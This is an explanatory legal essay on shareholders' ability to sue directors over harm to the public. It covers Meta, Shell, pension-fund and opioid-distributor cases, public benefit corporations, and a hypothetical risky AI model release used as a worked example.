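The calculation might still include the public's losses if shareholders bear some of them. Pension funds and index funds hold much of the stock in large companies, and they usually own stock in most other large companies too. An investor that owns the same fraction of every listed company receives that fraction of the AI company's expected gain of $18.8 billion and bears the same fraction of whatever a catastrophe would cost the other companies. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the investor expects to lose from the release if the total cost to those companies is more than $1.88 trillion, because 1% of $1.88 trillion is $18.8 billion.

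James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, made an argument of this kind in the Delaware Court of Chancery when he sued the directors, including Mark Zuckerberg, for running the company in a way that made it money but damaged the wider economy. Much of his complaint came from press reports on leaked internal documents. Meta's research had found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. According to memos, a change to Facebook's algorithm had increased users' engagement but made the site "an angrier place". McRitchie also pointed out that the board boasted of spending $5 billion on safety, while Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

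McRitchie's complaint was about losses to shareholders' portfolios, not about a loss to Meta. Delaware directors owe duties to "the corporation and its stockholders", and McRitchie argued that this meant stockholders as diversified investors, since sensible investors diversify. On that reading, directors would have to consider what was best for the economy as a whole. He also argued that Meta's directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock. Zuckerberg's was worth about $67.6 billion, and company guidelines required even outside directors to hold at least $750,000. If that counted as a conflict, the business judgement rule would not protect them, and they would have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair. If Delaware law did not already treat stockholders as diversified investors, McRitchie asked the court to change it, at least for companies large enough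 to affect the whole economy.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster assumed the facts in the complaint were true but still dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to their company's investors as investors in that company. He thought no Delaware decision had said so outright because everyone took it for granted, but that Delaware Supreme Court decisions depended on it and bound him.

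One of those was *Revlon* (1986), about the sale of a cosmetics company. Revlon's directors had favoured one bidder partly because it promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued. The Supreme Court held that this was disloyal to the shareholders. Many noteholders were probably shareholders too, since Revlon had given them the notes in exchange for some of their shares, but the court considered only their interests as shareholders in Revlon. Laster reasoned that directors likewise have no duty to protect shareholders' interests as owners of other companies.

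He was not persuaded that the law should change either. The legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock had pointed out that an investor who owns every competitor in an industry gains if they all produce less and charge more, which hurts customers. So what is best for a diversified investor may be bad for the public. The AI example has the same weakness, because harm to the public affects a portfolio only when it lowers the value of companies. A diversified investor would lose almost nothing from an accident that killed many people but did not change share prices.

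Laster called externalities "a serious concern" but thought a state's corporate law was "the wrong tool" for dealing with them. Legislatures can ban a harmful activity, tax it or subsidise an alternative. Delaware has about a million people, and a company that disliked its rules could incorporate in another state. Delaware can still forbid directors to break other laws for profit, which gives those laws more force. This division of labour is reasonable when a legislature has already acted, but it does not help against a new danger that no statute covers, as in the example of the AI release.

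The ruling leaves directors considerable freedom to be cautious, but a diversified shareholder cannot compel them to be. Laster rejected as a caricature the idea that directors must ignore the rest of society. He said they can and should consider its interests when these affect the company's long-term value, and that a company that becomes "a pariah" will not create lasting value for its own shareholders. A board that turned down the release in the example could defend its decision on that ground, and the business judgement rule would protect it.

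A company can use its charter to give its directors different duties. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) praises the opinion for setting out ways to do this while "rejecting compulsion by judicial fiat". The charter could limit the company's purposes, limit its powers, or state that the directors owe their duties for the benefit of diversified investors. Laster drafted a sample clause for each. One would confine the company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the whole economy, and a shareholder could ask a court to declare void anything the directors did outside that purpose. Such a clause could give shareholders real power over a dangerous release, but only once it is in the charter, and a founder who controls the votes can keep it out.

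### Why ClientEarth was suing

An English judge also considers whether the shareholder bringing the claim is acting in good faith. Shell argued that ClientEarth was using the lawsuit to publicise and advance its own policy agenda. Paul Benson, ClientEarth's lawyer, gave evidence that ClientEarth genuinely believed the claim was in the long-term interests of Shell, its shareholders and its employees.

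Trower saw no reason to doubt Benson's sincerity, but he held that an honest belief was not enough. He also asked why ClientEarth was suing, and applied a "but for" test from earlier cases. Under that test, a shareholder does not act in good faith if the claim's primary purpose is an ulterior one and the shareholder would not have sued without it. In one of those cases, *Iesini v Westrip Holdings* (2009), the claimants passed because their dominant purpose was to benefit the company.

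ClientEarth had only 27 shares in Shell and wanted to bring an enormous, complex and exceptionally expensive claim. Trower found that this raised a "very clear inference" that its real interest was not in Shell's success. He said ClientEarth had a "single-minded focus" on imposing its own views about climate strategy and had not produced enough evidence to rebut the inference. Newey agreed when he refused permission to appeal. He found it hard to imagine that ClientEarth held the shares as an investment, given its charitable objects.

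The views of Shell's other shareholders mattered too. Shell's strategy had won 88.4% of the votes at its annual meeting in May 2021, and the board's progress report won 80% a year later. Trower thought these votes would count strongly against permission. Shareholders with about 0.17% of the shares (12.2 million) had declared support for ClientEarth's claim, and holders of a similar number had said their position aligned with its arguments. ClientEarth could also point to resolutions by an activist group, Follow This, which had won 30.47% of the votes in 2021 and 20.29% in 2022. Trower read these as a request for more information about the strategy, and they did not persuade him that shareholders wanted a lawsuit.

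A shareholder vote for a strategy is fair evidence that shareholders think it is good for them, though it is not quite a vote against suing over it. The vote is much weaker evidence about danger to the public. In the AI example, shareholders with no other investments would have good reason to vote for the release.

#### The costs order

In England the losing side in a lawsuit usually pays the winner's legal costs. At the first stage of a derivative claim, however, a company that joins in uninvited normally pays for its own lawyers. Shell had joined in uninvited, with four barristers, but on 31 August 2023, in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*, Mr Justice Trower ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's costs for the whole case.

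Trower thought the case was far from normal. ClientEarth knew its claim would attract publicity, and even a finding of a prima facie case would have hurt Shell. ClientEarth was suing every director over a strategy for the future, rather than over specific wrongdoing that had caused a measurable loss. It held very few shares, and a full permission hearing would have been unusually expensive. Trower said he would probably have invited Shell to take part if it had not volunteered, and that without its help he might have decided the case needed a full hearing.

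ClientEarth objected that the order was unprecedented and would deter people from suing the directors of large, rich companies. Trower replied that the exception exists to spare companies the trouble of answering weak claims, not to limit claimants' financial risk. He added that ClientEarth could have asked for a cap on costs. Newey declined to interfere. Carnwath called the order an unfortunate precedent because it creates uncertainty for future claimants. He accepted that the importance of the case was a good reason to let Shell take part, but argued that if Shell had formally applied to join, the court could have dealt with costs then and ClientEarth could have sought protection.

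The financial risk is probably a serious deterrent to anyone suing directors over a possible AI catastrophe. Such a claim would attract publicity, challenge the company's plans and involve an expensive dispute about evidence. A small shareholder would have to expect to pay the company's lawyers if the claim failed at the first stage, and could recover nothing personally if it succeeded.

### A sincere claimant without a loss to the company

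Two academics, Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, brought *McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme*, a pension-scheme case that the Court of Appeal decided in July 2023. They sued partly over the lack of a plan to sell fossil-fuel investments, although the company that runs the scheme said it aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050. *Fossil fuel divestment, directors' duties, and derivative claims* (McGaughey, 2025) reports that the High Court had accepted their good faith at an early hearing, so their motives were not the problem.

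The scheme's company has no shareholders, and its only members were the directors. The academics therefore could not use the procedure in the *Companies Act 2006* and had to rely on the older, judge-made derivative claim. Lady Justice Asplin held that this claim requires a loss to the company that matches a loss to the claimants, and a benefit to the directors from their own wrongdoing. She regarded the matching loss as a way to ensure that the claimant has "a legitimate interest in the company's action".

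The fossil-fuel claim failed at once because there was no prima facie case that the company had lost anything. Climate Case Chart's summary, *McGaughey & Davies v. Universities Superannuation Scheme Limited*, says the court thought the academics were really challenging the company's investment policy as a trustee and should have sued it directly for breach of trust. The academics also complained about the scheme's rising running costs, and Solicitors Journal's *A further setback for climate litigation?* notes that the court thought this issue, unlike the fossil-fuel one, could support a derivative claim.

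McGaughey had argued that fossil-fuel investments had performed badly, and that the company has less money entrusted to it when the pension fund loses money. He also objected to requiring a loss in every case, because directors who use their powers for an improper purpose breach their duty even if the company loses nothing. That is a good objection to the general rule, but it was weaker in this case because the members had another way to sue. The court also ordered the academics to pay costs. USS (2023), the pension scheme, quotes Asplin's surprise that they had brought the action "in the form they did".

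The ruling does not fully apply to a company like Shell, because a shareholder who sues under the Act does not have to show that the directors gained personally. The academics' good faith did not make up for their failure to show a loss. ClientEarth's difficulty was its motives, which Trower counted against it even though he accepted that climate change posed a real financial risk to Shell.

### Suing mainly to prevent harm to the public

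A shareholder who cares about the public can still pass Trower's "but for" test. A pension fund with a large investment in an AI developer might fear both for its money and for people's lives, and it passes if it would have sued to protect the money alone. A charity that buys a few shares in order to sue will almost certainly fail. An employee who has most of their savings in the company's shares and believes that its next model could kill people would be a harder case, because the judge would have to decide whether they would have sued to protect their savings alone.

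Failing the test does not formally end the claim, because good faith is one of the factors the judge weighs. In practice it may come close, since Trower said doubts about good faith would "count strongly" against permission. The test was not essential to the result in the Shell case, because he had already found that no director trying to promote Shell's success would continue the claim, and that finding alone obliged him to refuse permission. Varottil, commenting on the May judgment, thought the remarks on good faith were arguably not binding for a similar reason, and that they placed too heavy a burden on activist shareholders.

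There is a decent case for the rule. The claim belongs to the company, and other shareholders bear most of the cost and disruption of pursuing it, while someone with 27 shares bears almost none. A claimant with a political aim might also reject a settlement that would suit the company, or prolong the case for publicity. Such a claimant can still propose a resolution at the annual meeting, where Trower thought disputes of this kind belonged.

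The case against the motive rule starts with section 263, which already screens out claims that would not serve the company. The motive rule therefore changes the outcome only when the claim might be worth pursuing for the company's sake. If the probability of catastrophe in the AI example were 20% instead of 1%, the company would expect to lose $4 billion from the release. A suit that stopped the release could then benefit the shareholders as well as the public, but a charity that sued for the public's sake would still fail the "but for" test.

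Carnwath argued similarly about Shell that every shareholder who sues has some purpose of their own, if only to protect the value of their shares, and that the question is whether this purpose coincides with the company's interests. He accepted that ClientEarth would probably not have sued without its policy agenda, but he thought the direct purpose of the claim was to benefit Shell by making its directors carry out a strategy they had chosen themselves.

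Inferring bad faith from a small shareholding would also count against any small shareholder in a very large company. If 12.2 million shares were about 0.17% of Shell, a judgment that made Shell £1 billion richer would have added less than £4 to the value of ClientEarth's 27 shares. Nobody would sue for that amount, so small shareholders who sue a very large company do so because they care about something else. A court that treats this as bad faith leaves derivative claims to large investors, who can often get a meeting with the board or sell their shares instead.

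On balance, the rule seems too strict for a claim that would benefit the company, but it makes little difference to the original example, where the probability of catastrophe is 1%. A suit to stop that release would cost the company an expected $18.8 billion, so it would probably fail even if the claimant's motives were purely financial.

### Public benefit corporations

Delaware lets a company change whose interests its directors must consider by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. As Laster notes, the directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the public benefit in the charter. In the AI example, directors would have to consider the potential victims' interests even if the victims' losses would never reach the company.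 Directors who turned down the release would not have to argue that doing so was good for shareholders.

The statute gives the directors strong protection in return. Under section 365 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, they owe no duty to outsiders based on the outsiders' interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. A decision about the balance satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The section sets no weight for each interest. A board that approved the release could point to the benefits that the example leaves out. If the board was informed and disinterested, a judge would have to find its view of those benefits indefensible to rule against it.

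Damages are unlikely even then. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, a failure to strike the balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the clause that exempts directors from damages. Under the same section, owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict, which rules out the argument McRitchie made about Meta's directors.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Shareholders of a $100 billion company would therefore need $2 billion of stock while it was private, but only $2 million once it was listed. A derivative suit would also have to meet the usual conditions, including demand futility.

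So the people who would suffer most of the $5 trillion of harm cannot enforce the directors' duty to consider them. They would depend on shareholders, who, as owners of that one company, expect to gain from the release. The diversified investors McRitchie had in mind are the most likely to act, because they may expect to lose more on their other shares than they gain on this one. In a public benefit corporation, they can at least argue that the directors failed to weigh the harm to everyone else.

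## Breaking the law as opposed to taking a risk: the opioid case

In the worked example, a Delaware board could defend the release of a dangerous AI model as a good bet for shareholders. If a statute had prohibited the release, that defense would not protect directors who knew about the prohibition, even if the company expected to gain billions of dollars after any fine. Shareholders with a Massey claim can therefore sue over danger to the public without having to persuade a judge that the board took too large a risk.

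### Where Delaware draws the line

The best-known statement of the rule comes from Strine's decision in the Massey coal-mine case: "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Directors who think a law is foolish can lobby to change it, but until it changes, they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

The law treats lawful risks in almost the opposite way. According to Strine, an essential purpose of the business judgement rule is to let directors take risky decisions in good faith without fear of losing their own savings if things go badly. If Massey's directors had honestly tried to run the mines lawfully and safely but had not succeeded, the claims against them would have failed even though 29 miners died, because the death toll is relevant to the company's loss but does not make an honest mistake disloyal.

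Massey's history made it hard for the directors to say they had tried to make the company obey the law. The company had pleaded guilty over the earlier fatal fire and had paid $20 million in 2008 to settle federal allegations of 4,500 breaches of its water-pollution permits. A jury had awarded $2 million to a safety inspector whom Massey had allegedly fired for reporting violations. The board had set up a safety committee to settle an earlier derivative suit, but violations rose again in 2009. The directors answered that Massey's violations per inspection day were close to the industry average, and that inspectors had become stricter with everyone.

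Strine thought these answers would deserve careful attention at a trial but could not defeat the claim at the outset, because the shareholders had alleged specific facts suggesting that the board was only making a token effort. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Massey Energy* ruling ended the suit in 2017, after the shareholders had lost their right to sue, but the judge agreed that they had alleged a viable oversight claim.

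Proving the claim would have been harder. Strine saw some tension in the idea that Blankenship, the chief executive, had planned to make money by knowingly taking risks that could destroy the mine, since the money came from the mine. Shareholders can prove that directors knew about law-breaking without proving that they foresaw a disaster. But shareholders must also connect the law-breaking to the company's loss, and directors who tolerated routine violations may never have imagined an explosion.

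### Duke Energy's coal ash

A company can commit crimes without its directors being disloyal, as the Delaware Supreme Court's *City of Birmingham Retirement and Relief System v. Good* (2017) illustrates. Duke Energy, an electricity company, stored toxic ash from its coal-fired power plants in unlined ponds. On 2 February 2014, a pipe burst beneath a pond in North Carolina and released 27 million gallons of ash slurry and wastewater into the Dan River. Duke had never inspected the pipe, although a station manager had recommended in both 2011 and 2012 that it spend $20,000 on camera inspections. Three subsidiaries pleaded guilty to nine violations of the federal Clean Water Act and paid $102 million in fines.

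Shareholders wanted the directors to reimburse the company. The guilty pleas were for negligence and didn't involve the directors, so the shareholders needed other evidence that the board knew Duke was breaking the law and chose to let it. They relied on presentations to the board. In 2012 a board committee heard that metals were leaching from the ponds into groundwater, and a 2013 slide described seepage from the ponds as unpermitted discharges.

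Justice Seitz, writing for the majority, thought the shareholders had quoted the slides selectively. The 2013 slide reported other people's allegations in lawsuits against Duke. The same presentations described how managers were monitoring groundwater at the ponds, informing the state about seeps, and preparing plans to close some of the sites. Because the directors had heard about the remedies along with the problems, Seitz did not think anyone could reasonably infer that they had consciously ignored the problems.

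The shareholders also argued that the state regulator was Duke's "captive". Before the spill, the regulator had negotiated a proposed settlement with a fine of only $99,000, though Duke earned $2.5 billion a year. The majority held that the shareholders needed facts showing that Duke had illegally colluded with a corrupt regulator and that the board was to blame, and that leniency alone was not enough. The settlement also needed a court's approval, and environmental groups could object to it.

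Strine, by then Chief Justice, was the only dissenter. He thought the facts supported an inference that Duke's "business strategy" was to run the company in a way that "purposely skirted, and in many ways consciously violated," environmental laws (quoted in Jim Hamilton Blog, 2017). The majority replied that Duke had certainly broken the law, but the question was what its directors knew and whether they had ignored it.

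The majority's result fits the rule in *Massey*, because a board that is moving towards compliance, even slowly, has not chosen to break the law. But it lets companies protect their directors easily, by accompanying every admission of a problem with a list of what managers are doing about it. *City of Birmingham Retirement and Relief System v. Good* (2017), by the law firm Morris James, raises the same concern. Minutes will rarely show a board hearing about misconduct without also hearing a promise to correct it, and a reader can't easily tell from the minutes whether the promise was sincere. Strine would have let the shareholders obtain more evidence to determine that.

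### A distributor's duty to report and to stop

The opioid case tested the same distinction on a much larger scale. AmerisourceBergen, now Cencora, is one of the three largest drug distributors in the United States. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, it needed a licence from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to distribute opioids and had to maintain effective controls against diversion, the movement of prescription drugs into non-medical use.

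The company had to identify suspicious orders from pharmacies, including those of unusual size or frequency and those that departed substantially from a normal pattern, and report them to the DEA. It could not ship a suspicious order until it had established that diversion was unlikely, as Lebanon County Employees’ Retirement Fund's *Appellants’ Opening Brief* (2023) explains. The company therefore already had a specific legal duty concerning danger to the public.

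However, the duty was imprecise. The directors complained in AmerisourceBergen's *Appellees' Answering Brief* (2023) that the definition of a suspicious order was vague and circular. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the DEA to give distributors more guidance. The DEA declined because the signs of a suspicious order vary between distributors and their customers. The company therefore had to use its judgement, and a board could honestly have misjudged what the law required.

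The shareholders alleged that AmerisourceBergen used its judgement to flag almost no orders as suspicious. The table gives the figures from their complaint, as the Delaware Supreme Court set them out in *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis* (2023), with a calculated rate in the last column.

| Year | Orders (millions) | Suspicious orders | Suspicious orders per million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
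| 2013 | 13.6 | 24,103 | 1,775 |
| 2014 | 20.8 | 14,003 | 674 |
| 2015 | 22.6 | 1,892 | 84 |
| 2016 | 24.1 | 139 | 6 |
| 2017 | 24.3 | 176 | 7 |
| 2018 | 26.5 | 489 | 18 |
| 2019 | 27.0 | 1,091 | 40 |

In 2015 AmerisourceBergen revised its monitoring programme so that the system flagged an order only if it met two criteria instead of one. The number of suspicious orders had already fallen in 2014, so the revision cannot explain the whole decline. A low number also doesn't prove a violation, since most orders may have been legitimate. But it is harder to explain why the company reported far fewer suspicious orders than a competitor. According to a US Senate report, AmerisourceBergen shipped 650 million doses of opioids to Missouri between 2012 and 2017 and reported 224 suspicious orders there. A competitor that shipped a comparable amount reported about 75 times as many.

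### What the shareholders knew and how they learned it

A shareholder who wants to show what a board knew needs documents held by the company, a difficulty ClientEarth faced in the Shell case. Section 220 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* partly solves this problem by letting shareholders inspect a company's internal records for a proper purpose before they sue.

The Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund, a Pennsylvania pension fund, asked to see AmerisourceBergen's board materials. By then, according to H2O's casebook summary *AmerisourceBergen Corporation v. Lebanon County Employees’ Retirement Fund*, the company had spent more than $1 billion on opioid-related legal matters, and some estimates put the cost of a global settlement as high as $100 billion. The company fought the request through a trial and an appeal, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the shareholders in December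 2020. It held that shareholders who want to investigate wrongdoing need a credible basis for suspecting it, but do not have to show that the suspected wrongdoing would support a lawsuit.

The shareholders received more than 26,000 pages, according to *AmerisourceBergen Corporation*, an account by Kessler Topaz, one of their law firms. On 30 December 2021 the fund and a Teamsters union health plan filed a derivative suit against the former head of compliance and nine directors, including the chief executive.

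The events in the shareholders' complaint began in 2007, when the DEA suspended the licence of an AmerisourceBergen distribution centre in Florida, alleging that it lacked proper controls. The company promised better monitoring and got the licence back two months later. That same year it agreed to buy Bellco, a distributor that sold mainly to independent pharmacies around New York and was also in trouble with the DEA. AmerisourceBergen used that trouble to negotiate a $45 million discount. It then tried to win more business from independent pharmacies. The shareholders alleged that it did so knowing that these pharmacies played an outsized part in opioid diversion.

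In 2013 the company was considering an alliance with the pharmacy chain Walgreens that would increase its orders for controlled substances by 213%. The company added four people to the two teams that dealt with diversion, which had nine people between them. Its internal auditors did not examine the controls against diversion between 2010 and mid-2017.

The complaint also described how little time the directors had spent on the problem. In early 2015 managers took 15 minutes to tell the board's audit committee about the revised monitoring programme, without mentioning how many suspicious orders the company was reporting. In August 2017 the full board spent 20 minutes on a presentation about diversion controls, which the shareholders alleged was the first that any director had asked for. The company had only 19 people working on diversion.

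Some of the more shocking evidence revealed a good deal about the company's attitude to compliance, but the shareholders had to prove what the directors knew. In 2011 Chris Zimmerman, the head of the compliance division, emailed colleagues a parody song that mocked people addicted to opioids as "Pillbillies". The company later promoted him to chief compliance officer.

By 2019 AmerisourceBergen faced about 1,800 lawsuits in federal courts and 270 in state courts. In 2021 it and other distributors agreed to a national settlement of $26 billion over 18 years. AmerisourceBergen had to pay more than $6 billion of this and improve its controls and the board's oversight of them.

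The shareholders argued that the directors had acted in bad faith in either of two ways:

- **A plan that put profit before the law.** Directors and managers expanded the business without expanding compliance to match, then adopted a monitoring programme designed to flag fewer orders. This was the Massey claim.
- **Years of ignored warnings.** Even if a majority of the defendants did not know about the faults in the monitoring system, they failed to respond to investigations, lawsuits and other red flags. This was the oversight claim.

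The directors denied both. They argued that the board had overseen a monitoring system and repeatedly improved it, that managers and outside experts had told them it complied with the law, and that no court had ever found the company liable.

### A wrong that goes on for years

Vice Chancellor Laster first considered the directors' argument that the shareholders had sued too late, since much of what they complained about had happened years before. In a ruling on 15 December 2022, he refused to dismiss the claims on that ground.

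No Delaware court had settled how to apply a time limit to directors who ignore warnings for years, according to the law firm McCarter & English's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Issue of First Impression*. If the time limit ran only from the first ignored warning, directors who kept ignoring warnings for long enough could no longer be sued. Laster instead used what he called a "separate accrual" approach, which treats a series of related decisions and conscious decisions not to act as a sequence of wrongful acts (Delaware Business Court Insider, 2022).

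If a board consciously ignores the same violation every year for ten years, this approach lets shareholders who sue in the tenth year challenge the most recent failures, even if it is too late to challenge the first. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Recent Developments in Delaware Law* (2023) notes that several of the alleged acts and failures to act at AmerisourceBergen were recent enough to sue over. The directors described the same ruling as barring much of the case. Both descriptions can be correct, because the approach bars only the claims about older failures.

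### Wrapped in red flags, but dismissed

A week later, on 22 December, Laster ruled on whether the shareholders had shown demand futility. To take control of the claim from the board, they needed specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

Laster thought the facts supported two stories. In one, the directors believed that the monitoring programme was lawful and were doing their jobs. In the other, they knew the company was reporting extremely few suspicious orders, understood that the programme had been revised to produce that result, and chose to do nothing. They could then offer improvements as a bargaining chip when the lawsuits settled. A judge at this stage has to accept the story that favours the shareholders if it is reasonable, and Laster thought it was. He wrote that the directors "did not just see red flags; they were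 wrapped in them", and counted more than 70 warnings in the complaint, including subpoenas, settlements and congressional reports.

He dismissed the suit anyway because of another court's decision. The city of Huntington and Cabell County, in West Virginia, had sued AmerisourceBergen and two other distributors for creating a public nuisance by supplying the opioids that fuelled a local epidemic. After a two-month trial, a federal judge ruled for the distributors on 4 July 2022, finding that they had substantially complied with their duties under the Controlled Substances Act, largely because the city and county had failed to prove otherwise.

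Laster's reasoning followed from the rule in *Massey*. Directors can't knowingly cause a company to break the law if the company hasn't broken it. He did not regard the West Virginia findings as binding on the shareholders, but he found them persuasive enough that he could no longer infer a violation. He thought both theories failed without one.

The US Department of Justice sued AmerisourceBergen a week after the dismissal. It alleged that the company had violated the Act "on a massive scale" and had intentionally designed the revised programme to flag fewer orders. The shareholders asked Laster to reconsider, and he refused. He ruled that the filing of the government's suit was new evidence rather than newly discovered evidence, a distinction that matters under the court's rules. He also ruled that the suit's contents would not change the outcome.

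The shareholders also made a more ambitious argument, that directors act in bad faith if they choose less compliance in the face of red flags, whether or not the company turns out to have broken the law. If a court accepted this, a director who ignored every warning would be no better off because the company happened to avoid a violation. Directors' duties would also depend less on a proven violation. The Supreme Court reversed Laster on other grounds and did not rule on the argument.

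### What the Supreme Court corrected

On 18 December 2023, all five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that Laster had been wrong to rely on the West Virginia findings. Justice Traynor's opinion was based on the rule for judicial notice, which allows a judge to accept something without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it, such as the law of another state or the date of a public holiday.

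Laster had used the rule for taking judicial notice of law. Traynor called this a "category error", because whether a distributor had complied with the Act was a question of fact, as the West Virginia judge had said. The rule for taking judicial notice of facts did not allow this either, since the shareholders reasonably disputed the finding and had not been parties to the West Virginia case. Although Laster had called the findings only persuasive, in practice he had let them decide the case.

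Traynor also objected that the West Virginia judgment came six months after the shareholders filed their complaint. A court has to judge demand futility as of the filing date. A binding ruling against the same shareholders could still end their right to sue, but the West Virginia judgment was not such a ruling.

Laster's approach has some appeal as a way to predict who would win, because a finding made after a two-month trial is better evidence of what happened than an untested complaint. But the trial concerned one city and one county, which lost partly because they failed to prove their claims, and another claimant with better documents might prove its case. The shareholders had also warned that a judge who relied on the ruling in an unfinished case would look foolish if an appeal court overturned it.

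In October 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed the West Virginia judgment and sent the case back to the trial court. It held, among other things, that the trial judge had taken too narrow a view of the distributors' duties under the Act. The reversal removed the finding on which Laster had based his dismissal, though it does not prove that AmerisourceBergen broke the law.

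#### The directors' other defences

The directors asked the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal even without the West Virginia findings, so Traynor also had to decide whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed. His answers to their arguments probably matter more to future boards than the point about evidence.

The directors argued that the law was too vague for anyone to infer that they had knowingly broken it. Traynor noted that they had barely raised this point to Laster, and also thought they should have resolved any uncertainty by 2017, when they were receiving many warnings. Directors can therefore plead an honest mistake about a vague rule, but that excuse is weaker once there are strong signs that they have misunderstood it.

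The directors also pointed out that the company had never admitted liability or lost a case. Traynor agreed with Laster that a settlement or a regulator's warning can show that directors knew of a violation, even without an admission or a finding. Otherwise, a company could settle every case and its directors would never be treated as knowing of a violation.

Delaware's statute protects directors who rely on experts in good faith. Traynor thought that this did not shield the directors, at least at the start of the case, because they had seen so many lawsuits and investigations over so many years. He did not say how many warnings it takes to outweigh an expert's reassurance, but a board with one contrary report is in a very different position from one with more than 70 warnings.

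The outcome differed from that of the Duke case mainly because the boards responded differently. Duke's directors had received reports that described both problems and steps to deal with them. AmerisourceBergen's directors had also held meetings about diversion, including several that they told the court Laster had not counted. But Traynor considered the number of meetings irrelevant. The reports showed how few suspicious orders the company was finding, and according to the shareholders, the directors did nothing about it.

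#### No finding of liability

As usual at this stage, the court did not decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Traynor acknowledged that the facts also supported inferences in the directors' favour, and left the question to further evidence and, if necessary, a trial.

He also explained in a footnote that the court used Laster's label without suggesting that *Massey* had created a claim separate from the oversight duty, but he fully endorsed the rule. The classification may matter to lawyers who draft complaints, but it doesn't change what directors are prohibited from doing.

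### How the suit ended, and three others like it

The case never went to trial. In March 2024 the Court of Chancery paused it so that a committee of AmerisourceBergen's directors could investigate the claims. The committee gave the shareholders more than 100,000 documents and deposition transcripts, totalling over 14 million pages. After mediation in June 2025, the parties agreed that the defendants' insurers would pay the company $111.25 million, according to BLB&G's *Lebanon County Employees’ Retirement Fund v. Steven H. Collis*, an account by another of the shareholders' law firms. The court approved the settlement on 13 November 2025, about two weeks after the Fourth Circuit's ruling.

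Before the shareholders' legal fees were subtracted, the payment was less than 2% of the $6 billion that AmerisourceBergen had agreed to pay in 2021. The insurers paid it, so the directors did not have to use their own money. None of the payment went to people with addictions or to bereaved families, although states and local governments were to receive money from the 2021 settlement.

Shareholders in other companies that handled opioids did about as well:

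- McKesson, another of the three large distributors, settled for $175 million in 2020. A federal judge in California, applying Delaware law, had allowed most of the case to proceed.
- Cardinal Health, the remaining large distributor, settled for $124 million in 2022. It is an Ohio company, so a federal judge there had applied Ohio law.
- Walmart settled for $123 million in 2024. Laster had dismissed some of the claims but let shareholders pursue the main ones about its pharmacies.

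None of the four cases went to trial, so they don't establish how much a board has to know before a court will order it to pay. They do show that shareholders can obtain settlements of more than $100 million when a company has broken, or plausibly appears to have broken, a law that protects the public. ClientEarth, by contrast, lost at the first stage and had to pay Shell's costs.

### Access to records since 2025

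The Delaware legislature has since made it harder for shareholders to prepare a case like this one. Amendments to section 220, signed in March 2025, limit an ordinary request for company records mainly to a list of formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the directors in connection with the board's actions, and recent annual financial statements. The shareholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and each record must relate specifically to that purpose.

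If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To obtain other records, such as emails, a shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential, which is hard to do without having seen them.

The change would not necessarily have stopped the AmerisourceBergen suit. The shareholders relied heavily on board papers, along with public reports and other people's lawsuits, and the amended law still gives access to minutes and presentations. The change should matter more when the formal record is reassuring and the problems appear only in managers' messages. In the Duke case, reassuring presentations were enough to defeat the suit. Shareholders who can see little beyond the formal record will find it harder to show that a board's promises of improvement were a pretence, and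 directors have more reason to make sure the minutes read well.

### A duty borrowed from a statute

Shareholders won the opioid ruling, in a case about a public disaster, because of the Controlled Substances Act. Congress had already required distributors to look for suspicious orders, report them and refuse to ship them. The Delaware court asked whether the directors had knowingly let the company disobey that law, which was meant to prevent such deaths. It did not weigh the company's profits against the deaths or ask how many deaths a reasonable board would accept.

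If Congress had never regulated distributors, AmerisourceBergen could have used the same monitoring programme, or none at all, without breaking a statute, and just as many people might have died. The company might still have lost money through lawsuits or falling sales, but shareholders could not have brought this Massey claim. Strine made a similar point about Massey when he said that mine-safety laws exist to protect miners, not stockholders, and target the incentive to profit by harming others.

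The directors' duty usefully supplements a law that already protects the public, particularly when fines are too low. A company that expects a $10 million fine for a practice worth $50 million has a financial reason to continue, but the duty of loyalty forbids its directors to continue for that reason. A derivative suit can also make the directors answer for a violation when the regulator has pursued only the company.

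The law also does not have to spell out every precaution. AmerisourceBergen's duty to maintain effective controls left many choices to the company, but directors who had seen enough warnings could not defend themselves simply by pointing to that freedom. A general statutory duty to operate safely, such as one for AI developers, could support a similar claim, although directors could more easily say they had honestly misunderstood it than a specific rule.

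Enforcement through shareholders is unreliable, however, because even an honest board may have a business reason not to pursue a good claim. Strine observed that a company may not benefit from proof that its directors caused widespread violations, since this could expose it to larger judgments, fines and punitive damages. The shareholders who sued AmerisourceBergen filed after the company had agreed to the national settlement. The settlement reduced this danger, but the Justice Department sued later.

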